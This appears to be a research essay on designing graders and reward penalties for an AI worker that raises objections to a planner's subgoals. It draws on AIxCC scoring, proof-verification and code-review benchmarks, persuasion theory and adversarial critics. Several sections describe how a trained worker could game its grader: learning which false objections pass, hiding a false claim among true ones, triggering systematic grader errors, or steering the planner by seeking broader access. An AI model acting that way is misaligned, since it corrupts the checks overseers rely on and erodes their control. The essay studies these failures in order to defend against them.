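The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, scored something close to the whole form. In the final, automated systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching C and Java programs for security flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. A system could submit an input that makes the program crash, which is the witness, and a patch, which is the alternative. It could also submit a bundle, stating that a certain patch repairs the flaw behind a certain input. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets the points:

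| Submission | Points if made at once |
|---|---|
| Input that reliably reproduces a crash | 2 |
| Patch that removes a known flaw and passes the functional tests | 6 |
| Correct verdict on a bug report from the organisers | 1 |
| Correct bundle of input and patch | Half their combined points, plus 3 if it includes the matching bug report |
| Incorrect bundle of input and patch | Minus half their combined points |

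The points for inputs, patches and verdicts fall steadily to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiply a team's total on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. This penalises moderate error only lightly. A team with r = 0.5 loses about 6% of its total, while a team with r = 0.1 loses about 66%.

Before that multiplier is applied, an input, a patch and a bundle that are all correct and submitted promptly earn 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points. If the patch fails, the same three submissions earn 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 point, less than the 2 points for the input alone. A team could add a written explanation to a bundle, but the explanation did not affect the score.

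To test a patch, the organisers applied it, rebuilt the program and ran the available functional tests. After the deadline, they also ran the patched program on every input known to trigger the same flaw, including those from rival teams. Trail of Bits, which later came second, welcomed this rule in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) because it favours patches that address the root cause over patches that filter out one particular input. A grader with only one worker has no rivals' inputs, so it would have to write its own variations on the worker's test.

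According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues later reviewed the competition's records in *SoK* (2026) and counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points, including 171.0 for patches, 136.2 for bundles and 79.6 for inputs. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

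Of the 99 bundles, 91 were correct. Seven of the eight failures contained patches that didn't work and only one linked a patch to the wrong flaw, so fixing a flaw was evidently harder than matching a patch to its flaw.

A patch can also pass the tests and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler patching agents, both running a model from early 2025, the triggering inputs and crash reports for the planted flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from an agent built for security work. Some patches stopped an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds but left its cause in place. Another removed a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The rival teams' inputs might have exposed a few of these patches, but probably not the one with the wrong colours, which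 no longer crashed.

The human review took two person-weeks, and no grader has that much time within an episode. If a grader upholds an alternative, the planner should therefore assume only that the fix passed certain named checks, and should read the change before adopting it.

### Steering the plan

Asking for an alternative gives the worker some influence over the project. A planner in a hurry may adopt whatever fix the worker proposes, and usually several fixes would pass the grader's checks. The worker could propose moving all tax data into a new service, or ask for write access to the live database so that it can repair any job that breaks. Either might keep the export running. Over dozens of subgoals, suggestions like these could take the project in a direction the planner never intended.

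Myopic training removes one motive for this, but it doesn't remove habits from earlier training, and a planner can gradually follow a worker's suggestions even if the worker has no goal in making them. A grader can give every alternative that passes the same reward, so that ambitious ones get nothing extra, and reject changes that go beyond the named flaw.

AIxCC had rules of this kind. It treated patches that introduced new functionality as malicious, and when a team's patches overlapped, it gave priority to the more specific ones. It also ruled out unrealistic repairs, such as deleting every instruction to free memory because a program frees the same piece twice. The organisers wrote these rules to stop teams from gaming the score, and there seems to be no experiment on whether similar rules would stop a worker from steering a planner. Limiting the size of changes would also block some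 honest responses, because a bad subgoal sometimes calls for a large change.

### People who have to bring solutions

The Irish Times' *How to encourage your team to speak about problems* argues against the management saying "Don't bring me problems; bring me solutions", partly because it can keep problems from surfacing. An AI that may object only when it has a fix could likewise keep problems to itself. The article is an opinion piece, but there is some research on the point. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) examines beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. One is that nobody should raise an issue without proof or a clear solution.

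Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams for *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. They found that members of a team or organisation tend to share such beliefs. The shared beliefs also helped to explain people's motives for staying silent, beyond what the organisation's climate and managers' openness could explain. This result concerns the beliefs in general, not the one about solutions.

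Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, examined beliefs about speaking up separately among 1,032 employees of an investment firm. The belief that one needs solid data or solutions predicted how much employees said they spoke up to their superiors. It predicted supervisors' ratings of how much employees spoke up only in combination with employees' confidence in their own creativity. Greater confidence appeared to worsen the belief's negative effect, although Starbuck had expected it to soften the effect.

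This is weak support for the worry, because both surveys recorded only what people believed. Neither measured whether the number of reports changed after a manager introduced the rule. The belief also covers both proof and solutions, so the results can't show which of the two keeps people quiet. If the need for proof is the main deterrent, the evidence field is a bigger problem than the request for an alternative.

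An AI worker has no career to protect, so the human psychology may not carry over. A more direct concern is that if an objection earns no reward without an alternative, training will make such objections rarer, even when the worker can point to a failing test.

### Required, optional or scored separately

Requiring an alternative gives the planner the most help with each objection, but it keeps the worker from reporting flaws it can demonstrate but not fix, and some flaws have no fix. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams found 54 planted flaws and left 11 of them unpatched. If the organisers had accepted inputs demonstrating a flaw only when they came with a working patch, nobody would have reported those 11. A strict requirement also encourages the worker to fill the field with something like "review the migration plan", which no grader can mark wrong.

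The competition's semifinal had the reverse requirement, accepting a patch only if the same team had triggered the flaw. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this held back systems that wrote good patches but struggled to find flaws, and the organisers dropped the rule for the final. In the final, three systems patched flaws in the program shadowsocks that they had never triggered. The same mistake occurred in five places in one large function, and some systems recognised the pattern and fixed every instance together.

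An optional field with no reward avoids these losses, but it gives the worker no reason to look for a fix. The worker would probably learn to leave the field empty most of the time, because searching takes effort and a poor suggestion can only make the objection look worse.

Scoring the alternative separately seems the best of the three. The grader first decides on the evidence whether the flaw is real, then adds extra credit if the alternative passes its own checks. A worker that has proved a flaw but has no remedy can write "none found" and keep full credit for the flaw. A bad remedy earns no extra credit, but the failing test still counts as evidence of the flaw. The final of the AI Cyber Challenge nearly worked this way, except that a failed patch in a bundle also reduced the points for the input.

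The size of the addition still matters. The competition awarded three times as much for a patch as for a triggering input, on the ground that a patch directly solves the maintainers' problem. At the same ratio, a worker with time to follow up only a few suspicions would score highest by pursuing the flaws that are easiest to fix, and it might never get to the ones that most need the planner's attention.

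## Checking the claims within the episode

The grader receives the worker's objection about `tax_region` as a completed form and has to reach a verdict before the episode ends. It can run the checks in a fixed order, so that if an early one fails, it can skip the rest.

| Step | What a program can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the evidence is genuine | Find the planner's sentence in the subgoal and line 88 in the named version of the file; run the test on a clean copy of the database, with and without the planned change | Very little, unless the test looks rigged |
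| 2. Confirm that it supports the stated flaw | Compare the error message with the one the worker predicted | Whether a quotation means what the worker takes it to mean; whether a counterexample falls under the planner's statement |
| 3. Decide whether the flaw is serious | Look for the export in the list of nightly jobs, which the planner said must keep running | Anything the planner left unsaid |
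| 4. Check the alternative | Apply the change and rerun the test and the nightly jobs | Whether the change goes further than the flaw requires |
| 5. Return a verdict | Combine the results by a fixed rule | Nothing |

The grader upholds the objection if the first three steps succeed. It rejects the objection if one of them shows that the worker was wrong, for example because the export runs normally without the column. If the grader can't finish a step within its budget, the verdict is unresolved. The grader gives the alternative a separate result.

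A rejection applies only to the objection as written. If the worker cited the wrong file, the planner's sentence may still be false, and another job may still read the column.

An objection may also contain several claims. In their mathematics benchmark, Marro and colleagues upheld a criticism that mixed true and false claims as long as one claim identified a material error. They reserved the right to reject criticisms with too many claims but never had to use it. That right might be needed with a worker in training, which could attach any number of guesses to one solid finding. It seems safer to give each claim its own verdict.

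### Judging one proposed error at a time

The second and third steps require most of the judgement. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVERIFY, a system that performs very similar steps on mathematical proofs. It screens AI-written solutions before human experts read them. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so the aim is to reject as many invalid ones as possible while rejecting almost no valid ones.

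OSVERIFY splits the work between an error proposer and an error validator. The proposer, a language model, first reads the whole solution and lists suspected errors. It then divides the solution into two parts, divides each part again where that makes sense, and searches every piece separately with access to the full text. For each suspected error, it must quote the passage, state what is wrong and explain how the error affects the conclusion.

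The validator receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It answers NOT-REAL if the error doesn't exist, MINOR if the error exists but doesn't invalidate the solution, and SUBSTANTIAL if it does invalidate the solution. In the basic version, both roles use the same model with different instructions.

Under its instructions, the validator must restate the exact claim under attack and check that a counterexample meets every condition of that claim before accepting it. A problem from one of the study's datasets shows why this is manageable. It concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. One solution asserted that every interior cut runs all the way across, and expert annotators had marked the solution as valid.

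Nie and colleagues refuted the assertion with a square whose top half is one rectangle and whose bottom half is two smaller squares. The cut between the two small squares stops at the centre, which is a corner of only two pieces, so the example meets the condition about corners. Anyone can check this counterexample on a sketch in a few seconds, but the annotators had gone through the whole proof step by step and missed the mistake.

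The rejection rule is short. The validator judges each proposed error e several times, usually 16, and p(e) is the share of those votes that say SUBSTANTIAL. The score of the solution is

s = max p(e)

taken over all its proposed errors, or 0 if there are none. OSVERIFY rejects the solution if s is at least t, a threshold chosen to keep the false rejections within a set limit. Suppose three proposed errors receive 2, 5 and 15 of the 16 votes. The score is 15/16, and the two weaker suspicions don't affect it. A critic therefore gains nothing by piling up doubts that the validator mostly dismisses. But each further proposal is another chance for a false error to pass, and one is enough to reject a sound proof.

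### How much easier the narrower question is

Nie and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure the benefit of narrowing the question. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen item the judge should reject has a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen item it should pass, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two invalid proofs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two valid ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the invalid proof scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

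On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors. The two scores are not directly comparable, because people had labelled the solutions valid or invalid, while a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, had labelled the proposed errors. Some proposed errors may also be so plainly baseless that they are easy to sort.

It is fairer to compare how many invalid solutions each method rejects in the end. The researchers used three datasets:

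- Putnam100 has 108 solutions to problems from a university mathematics competition. The 50 valid ones are official solutions, and the 58 invalid ones come from AI models.
- Hard2Verify has 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, of which 37 are valid.
- FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions to 20 research problems, some by people and some by AI systems. Of these, 35 are valid.

In the comparison method, the same model judged each whole solution 16 times, and the score was the share of votes to reject. The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected when allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

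| Dataset | Votes on whole solutions | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Even without training, separating the search from the check helped on all three. With another model, gpt-5-mini, the gain was about 25 percentage points on Putnam100, 17 on FirstProof-Eval and 3 on Hard2Verify. The researchers chose fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability.

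The comparison method, which votes on whole solutions, did no better on Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval with 64 votes than with 16, so the gap remained. The validator also helped when a different system proposed the errors. When Nie and colleagues added it to an existing system in which several models debate a solution, the rejection rate on Hard2Verify rose from 78.8% to 84.6%. This setup is closer to a grader's position, because a grader doesn't choose who writes the objections.

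The validator was trained on 1,687 proposed errors with known labels. It received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and either NOT-REAL or MINOR counted as correct when the proposed error should not cause the solution to be rejected. Training helped most on Putnam100, which resembles much of the training material. It could add little on Hard2Verify, because the untrained validator already rejected nearly every invalid solution in which the proposer had found a substantial error, and a validator cannot confirm errors that were never proposed.

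The labels partly depended on reference answers. For each invalid solution, a model with access to the reference answer judged every proposed error five times, and the researchers kept an error as a positive example only if at least three verdicts were SUBSTANTIAL. A planner's subgoal has no reference answer, but a developer might use old subgoals whose faults have since been discovered. Using them would not make any worker's present reward depend on later events, but collecting enough of them could take a while.

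### Small numbers, strict limits and cost

The 5% limit allows only two mistaken rejections among the 50 valid solutions in Putnam100 and one in each of the other datasets. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for the main comparison using the same solutions on which they reported results. In a separate test on Putnam100, they set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions. OSVERIFY then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones, so reusing the solutions doesn't seem to explain the main result.

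A grader that must almost never make a particular kind of mistake needs more votes. With no false rejections allowed, raising the number of votes from 10 to 30 increased the rejection rate on FirstProof-Eval from 38.7% to 56.5%. But voting takes a lot of compute. On Hard2Verify, 16 votes used roughly 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for each proposed error, and checking the errors took about twice as much compute as proposing them. A test run settles most of an objection like the one about `tax_region`, so the grader can save its votes for the parts that no program can decide.

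The limit also protects the solutions by making the validator less likely to confirm an error. The validator's instructions say that wrongly failing a solution is worse than missing a flaw. Whether a grader should have the same priority depends on the project. A false alarm delays a planner by a few minutes, but missing the flaw in the `tax_region` subgoal would stop billing.

Judging how serious a flaw is requires its own standard. Under the validator's instructions for Hard2Verify, omitting a nontrivial argument that the proof needs counts as substantial, even if the final answer is right. The instructions for FirstProof-Eval accept the outline that an expert might write, so the same omission can be minor. A grader, like the validator, has to be told which standard applies. For the clearest cases, this question would work: "Does the subgoal, as written, break a condition that the planner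 stated?"

A paper can have a real flaw without its main conclusions being wrong. Using stronger models, OSVERIFY found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. In another project, OSVERIFY screened candidate proofs for an AI problem solver. Together they proved three open conjectures, and experts confirmed the proofs.

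Nie and colleagues trained only the validator. The proposer gained nothing when the validator accepted a false error, so its false errors were ordinary mistakes. A worker rewarded for upheld objections would gradually learn which false objections its grader tends to accept, so the rates in the table may not hold for such a worker.

### How weak a grader can be

A worker may understand its task much better than the grader does. Marro and colleagues tested whether weaker judges can still rule on specific claims. Each of eight language models wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 questions. The other seven models tried to answer each question, and the model that wrote it could then accept or attack each answer.

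After an attack, the two models could debate for up to five turns each. The models outside the dispute then voted on the claim, and if they were not unanimous, a human adjudicator decided. Of roughly 620 claims against answers, the panels upheld 566 and rejected 10. The remaining 44 went to people.

The adjudicators all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and skip questions outside their competence. A second person reviewed any ruling made with low confidence. The work took about 90 hours. People ruled on 186 claims in total, including claims from preliminary experiments and claims about the questions themselves. If the 90 hours cover all of them, each claim took about half an hour, which is a long time for an episode to wait for a ruling.

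The researchers then let each of the eight models replace the human adjudicators and ranked the models again by how well they answered. They compared each new ranking with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. Three of the replacements, including GPT-3.5, which answered only about 16% of the questions correctly, produced exactly the human ranking. The other five scored 0.976, meaning that two neighbouring models had swapped places.

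This supports weak graders less than it seems to, because the ranking could hardly have come out differently. People had decided only 44 claims, while about 1,900 results went into the ranking, and the models differed greatly in ability. An adjudicator could have got many of the 44 wrong without moving any model more than one place.

The claims were also nearly all true. A grader that upheld every claim without reading it would have agreed with the unanimous panels 98% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a weak grader can recognise false objections, which a worker in training might learn to produce.

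In one published example, an answer confused the Hilbert–Schmidt norm with the trace norm, two different measures of an operator's size. The critic pointed this out, and the model that wrote the answer conceded. GPT-3.5, a weak judge, still ruled for the answer on the grounds that the model had acknowledged the mistake. Several stronger judges upheld the critic's claim.

Marro and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they warn against extending the method to fields where errors have no witnesses. The disputed passage in a mathematical argument usually contains everything the adjudicator needs, and adjudicators broadly agree on what counts as a valid step. A worker's objection may depend on facts outside the subgoal, such as whether Finance still uses a report. A worker may also object that a plan is too risky, which two competent people could disagree about even after reading everything.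 Objections to code fall in between. A grader can run a test, but the benchmark doesn't show that a weak grader would interpret the result as a human expert does.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) shows what a grader would miss if it skipped the second step and credited the worker for objecting whenever the subgoal has a flaw. The benchmark contains 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Both modules in a pair are meant to meet the same specification, but only one passes its simulation tests.

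Twelve language models reviewed the modules one at a time without running them. They called each module correct or buggy and gave a short reason, with the option to abstain. Eleven of the twelve accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. They differed much more in how many correct modules they rejected, from 2% to 59%. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the bugs but also rejected 59% of the correct modules, so a high catch rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer can tell buggy modules from correct ones.

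Mahmud therefore examined the reasons behind all 1,309 correct detections. Two models from different companies compared each reason with the known defect, and a third settled their disagreements. The reason matched the real defect in 94% of cases. But Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the buggy modules, correctly explained the defect in only 41% of all buggy modules. In 12 of its 84 detections, it described a defect that did not exist, and in 23 its reason was too vague to identify one.

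In one case, the specification required all sequential logic to respond to the rising edge of the clock. The buggy module broke this rule because its reset could act at any moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both called the module buggy, but they attributed the bug to a construct that the language permits and never mentioned the reset. An engineer who followed their advice would have rewritten a correct line and left the bug in place. A grader that checked only the verdict would have given both models full credit, but both objections would fail the second step of the procedure.

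The models behind the 94% figure earned nothing for a correct verdict with a false reason, so the figure does not show that the second step rarely matters. If a developer rewarded verdicts alone, a worker could raise its score by objecting more often and putting less effort into its reasons, at least where flawed subgoals are common.

Mahmud's judges had an easier job than a grader would, because they could see the correct module and the failed simulation beside the reason they were judging. Mahmud checked the 50 reasons that the judges had labelled as false claims and confirmed 48. Even with this help, both judges rated explanations from their own company's models more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points. A developer might at least avoid using a grader from the same model family as the worker.

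The causes of the false rejections are also useful to a grader. Some reviewers misapplied the rules of the language, and others invented requirements that were not in the specification, such as a time limit or a style of reset. A worker could invent requirements for a subgoal just as easily, and asking it to quote the planner's condition would expose most of them.

However, on the one module that all twelve reviewers supposedly got wrong, they had read the specification correctly. The module disagreed with the specification's table of required outputs, and the tests had missed the discrepancy. A grader that treats the planner's existing tests as the final authority could likewise reject a correct objection.

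### Reasons before verdicts

Mahmud's standard form put the verdict before the reason. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. For instance, Gemma 4 worked through a module's logic and concluded that the module was buggy, but it had already entered "correct" in the verdict field.

When Mahmud put the reason first and told the models to trace the circuit step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Two other models that had given short answers improved by 11 or 12 percentage points. When the two changes were tested separately on these three models, putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. Asking for a step-by-step trace after the verdict made the answers much longer but slightly less accurate. Models that already reasoned at length gained little from either change.

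A model used as a grader should therefore write down what it found at each step before it gives a verdict. This takes almost no extra work, though it makes some models accept more buggy code. When GPT-4.1 mini did this, it rejected far fewer correct modules but accepted 14% of the buggy ones, up from 2.6%.

Mahmud also had three models judge each module five times and took the majority verdict, which did not help. All five votes agreed on 93–94% of the modules, so the mistakes were mostly systematic. Repeating a judgement makes a grader more consistent but can't correct a rule it has misunderstood. Extra votes did help in OSVERIFY, where Nie and colleagues used them to rank specific errors finely enough for a strict threshold, but the gain levelled off.

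### When the grader can check only part of the case

Some objections rest on more claims than the grader can check. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) works out the best rule for a simple version of this problem. A speaker asks a listener to accept a request, and whether the listener should accept depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. In the paper's first example, a job applicant describes two previous jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one of the applicant's former employers.

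Suppose the worker's objection to dropping `tax_region` is sound only if the export reads the column and Finance still uses the exported file. Suppose also that the grader has time to check only one of these claims. The worker aims to have the objection upheld whether or not it is sound, so it always says that both claims are true. The table gives the probability of a wrong verdict in three situations.

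| Grader's rule | Both claims true | Only the first true | Only the second true | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every objection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always check the first claim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Check one claim at random | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can bring the sum below 1, a result they call the L-principle. Suppose a worker's claims are both true and it presents its case as well as possible. If the grader rejects the case, that is a mistake. If the grader upholds the case, it has checked at most one claim, so another worker for whom only that claim is true could have presented the same case and wrongly succeeded. However the grader chooses what to check, it makes a mistake in at least one of three situations: both claims are true, only the first is true, or only the second is true.

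Changing the rule only trades one kind of mistake for another, so the best rule depends on how often objections are sound. Let δ be the probability that an objection is sound. Rejecting everything gives a wrong verdict with probability δ. Checking one claim at random gives a wrong verdict with probability at most (1 − δ)/2, because an unsound objection gets through no more than half the time. Both values are one third when δ is one third, and for any other δ one of them is below one third. A grader that picks the better rule is therefore wrong at most a third of the time.

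Sometimes the grader does better by letting the speaker choose what to show. In another of their examples, each of two facts is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the request is justified if the numbers add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker does best by checking one number and accepting if it is at least ½, which gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the listener instead lets the speaker present either number and accepts if it is at least ⅔, the error rate falls to a sixth, and no other rule does better. This is an argument for letting the worker choose which evidence the grader checks, and for requiring that evidence to be strong.

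Checking at random is better than following a fixed rule when the claim is that two things differ. Suppose a worker says that two documents give different data types for a column, where there are three possible types and all nine combinations are equally likely. Opening one document reveals nothing about whether they differ. The grader can ask the worker to write down the type each document gives, then open one at random. The worker must commit to both statements before it learns which one the grader will check. If the documents agree, the worker has to misreport one of them and gets caught half the time. The grader is then wrong in one case in six, compared with at least two in nine if it chooses the document by any fixed rule.

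### Where a trained worker departs from the theory

Glazer and Rubinstein's speaker knows both facts, but a worker may sincerely and mistakenly report that Finance uses the file. Its false claims may then be the hardest to investigate, for both the grader and the worker.

The theory also assumes that the speaker knows the listener's rule and picks the message most likely to succeed. A trained model learns about the rule only through its rewards. Early in training, it may tell the truth when a lie would do better. Later, it may find errors in the listener's checking, which the theory leaves out by assuming that the listener's single check is always accurate. The results from OSVERIFY and the hardware benchmark show that a model's checks are sometimes inaccurate.

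The theory assumes that the proportion of unjustified requests is fixed, so the listener can choose a rule to suit it without changing it. This assumption probably matters most here, because training can change the proportion. If an unsound objection passes half the time and brings no penalty when it fails, the worker has a reason to raise more of them. A developer could choose the best rule for today's objections and find, after some weeks of training, that it no longer suits the ones the worker has learned to make.

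The listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's model also cannot punish a speaker for a false claim. A developer can reduce the worker's reward when a claim fails a check, so lying can lower the worker's expected reward even if the grader checks only half the claims.

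## Setting the reward

A developer who wants to penalize the worker for failed claims has to decide how large the penalty should be. Suppose the worker earns 1 when the grader upholds its objection, loses c when the grader rejects it, and gets 0 for staying silent. The size of c then determines how sure the worker should be before it objects.

### How sure the worker has to be

Let p be the probability that the objection is right, and assume for now that the grader always finds out. The expected reward for objecting is

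p·1 − (1 − p)·c

If a correct objection earns 1 and a wrong one loses c, a worker that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)c from objecting. This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c), so the threshold is 50% for c = 1, 75% for c = 3 and 90% for c = 9. With c = 3, a worker that is 80% sure the billing export reads `tax_region` expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and gains by objecting. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it does better to stay silent or run another test first.

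*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for testing language models. A model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t), so the penalty is 3 points when t = 75%. The paper recommends stating t in the instructions so that a model can adjust to it. A planner could set a low threshold for a payroll step, such as 25% (c = 1/3), to invite weak suspicions, and require near-certainty for objections to a cosmetic step.

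A worker may need special training to follow such a request. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), methods that train with one fixed penalty give the model a single level of risk tolerance, and an earlier attempt to vary the threshold from prompt to prompt failed to make the model behave differently at different thresholds. The paper's own method trains a model to adapt its decision to the threshold in the prompt.

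The rule also assumes that the worker loses no other reward by objecting. In the customer-record example, the episode ended with either the merged file or an objection, so a worker that objected would give up whatever the finished file earns. If the file earns v, objecting earns more on average only when p exceeds (c + v)/(1 + c). For c = 3 and v = 0.5, this threshold rises to 87.5%, and for v = 1, even a worker that is certain gains nothing by objecting. The developer can avoid this by giving the worker v whether it delivers the file or objects.

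Unresolved claims need a value too. The obvious value, zero, favours claims that are easy to confirm and hard to refute. An example is "Something in the code still reads this column", because a single hit confirms it but a failed search does little to refute it. Suppose the grader would always confirm such a claim if it were true, but could refute it only half the time if it were false. With c = 3, the bar then drops to 60%, because half of the worker's mistakes go unpenalised.

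### When the grader checks only one part

Suppose the objection about `tax_region` has three parts: the export reads the column, it runs every night, and it has no fallback if the column is missing. The objection is sound only if all three are true. The grader has time to check only one part, picks it at random, checks it without error, and upholds the objection if that part is true. Assume also that an unsound objection has exactly one false part, the hardest case to catch.

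A worker that knows its objection is unsound gets away with it two times in three. Its expected reward is

(2/3)·1 − (1/3)·c = (2 − c)/3

so bluffing pays unless c exceeds 2.

If the worker is unsure, and its objection is sound with probability p, it expects

p + (1 − p)·(2 − c)/3

For c = 3 this equals p − (1 − p)/3, which is positive once p exceeds 25%. Under full checking, the same penalty set the threshold at 75%, but now objections that are probably false can be rewarded. To restore the 75% threshold, the expression has to be zero at p = 3/4, which gives (c − 2)/3 = 3, so c = 11.

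The same reasoning works for other amounts of checking. Let q be the probability that the grader catches an unsound objection. The worker earns 1 unless its objection is unsound and the grader catches it, which leaves the worker 1 + c worse off. Its expected reward is therefore 1 − (1 − p)·q·(1 + c), and a bar of t requires

c = 1/(q·(1 − t)) − 1

| What the grader checks | q | c needed for a bar of 75% |
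|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 1 | 3 |
| Two parts of three | 2/3 | 5 |
| One part of three | 1/3 | 11 |
| One part of ten | 1/10 | 39 |

The last row shows how a worker could protect a false statement by combining it with nine true ones. A limit on the number of parts would prevent this with fewer drawbacks than a penalty of 39.

Large penalties also require a very accurate grader. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects one sound objection in ten. With c = 11, a worker that is certain of its case has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.2, so it will never object. With c = 3, its expected reward is 0.6. The worker gains from objecting only when the chance that the grader upholds the objection is above c/(1 + c), and that chance equals the chance that the objection is true only if the grader makes no mistakes. When the budget allows, checking more parts is safer than raising the penalty.

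All of this arithmetic treats the grader's errors as random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reinforcement learning verifiers, calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. For example, if a grader upholds every objection with a log file attached, then q is 0 for those objections and no penalty will discourage them.

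Even a fairly low error rate can ruin a reward. *RLVP* (2026) compared a fixed rule with a learned critic as ways of penalising an agent's violations. In one setting, the rule worked in every training run. The critic caught every violation the rule caught, but it had a false-positive rate of about 6% and achieved nothing as a reward. A frozen copy of the critic failed in the same way, so *RLVP* attributes the failure to the false positives. This result favours using programs for whatever they can decide.

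### Credit for part of the form

Since the objection form has several fields, a developer might give a small reward for each one the worker fills in correctly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tested a similar idea. A model had to refute false mathematical statements by finding an object that satisfies the hypotheses but violates the conclusion. One version of the reward gave credit only for complete success, and the other gave partial credit, with a weight of 0.25 on the hypotheses and 0.65 on the conclusion.

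Both versions succeeded about half the time (50.2% with partial credit and 49.7% without). When they failed, the model with partial credit tended to offer objects that met the hypotheses but did not contradict the conclusion, while the model without it tended to abstain. Abstaining is much better for a planner, at least while flawed subgoals are rare. If the developer rewarded accurate quotation by itself, the worker could earn credit by attaching accurate quotations to false objections. The developer should therefore reward the fields that establish the flaw together or not at all, and give separate credit only for the proposed alternative.

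### A critic trained on checked claims

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained critics with almost this kind of reward. The method, reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, first appeared in a November 2025 preprint. It addresses the difficulty of checking long texts, which have to meet many requirements at once. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts, and checking all of them in every draft the model writes takes a lot of work.

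Let R(a, k) be 1 if text a meets requirement k and 0 if it doesn't. The text meets every requirement exactly when the smallest of these values is 1. The researchers therefore train a generator to maximise R and a critic to minimise it:

max over generators, min over critics, of E[ R(a, k) ]

Here the generator writes a, and the critic chooses the k that it thinks most likely to fail. An outside validator then checks that one requirement. If the text fails, the critic gets 1 and the generator 0. If it passes, the generator gets 1 and the critic 0. Each round of training has four steps:

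1. The generator writes several texts for the same prompt, ten for a biography or eight for a programming problem.
2. The critic reads each text and names points that are probably wrong, four per biography or two per program.
3. The validator checks the points.
4. A training algorithm makes the generator favour texts that passed over texts that failed, and makes the critic favour points that the validator confirmed over points that it did not.

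For biographies, the critic gives a short reason, a sentence number and the false claim in at most eight words. The validator first confirms that the sentence contains the claim, since otherwise a critic could invent an error and report it. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The reason doesn't affect the reward.

For programs, the critic supplies only a test input. The validator runs it on the program and on a reference solution, and counts any difference in output as a failure. The critic can't get the expected value wrong because it never states one. Another AI model wrote the reference solutions. Nearly all of them passed the dataset's own tests, but any mistake in them becomes a mistake in the reward.

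The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. FactScore is the share of a biography's facts that the checking procedure finds correct.

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Learned reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
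| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than the method that verified everything. Its biographies contained fewer errors, though also slightly fewer correct facts. The test covered only 50 people, but the advantage remained when Wu and colleagues repeated the training three times with a smaller model (0.831 on average, against 0.793).

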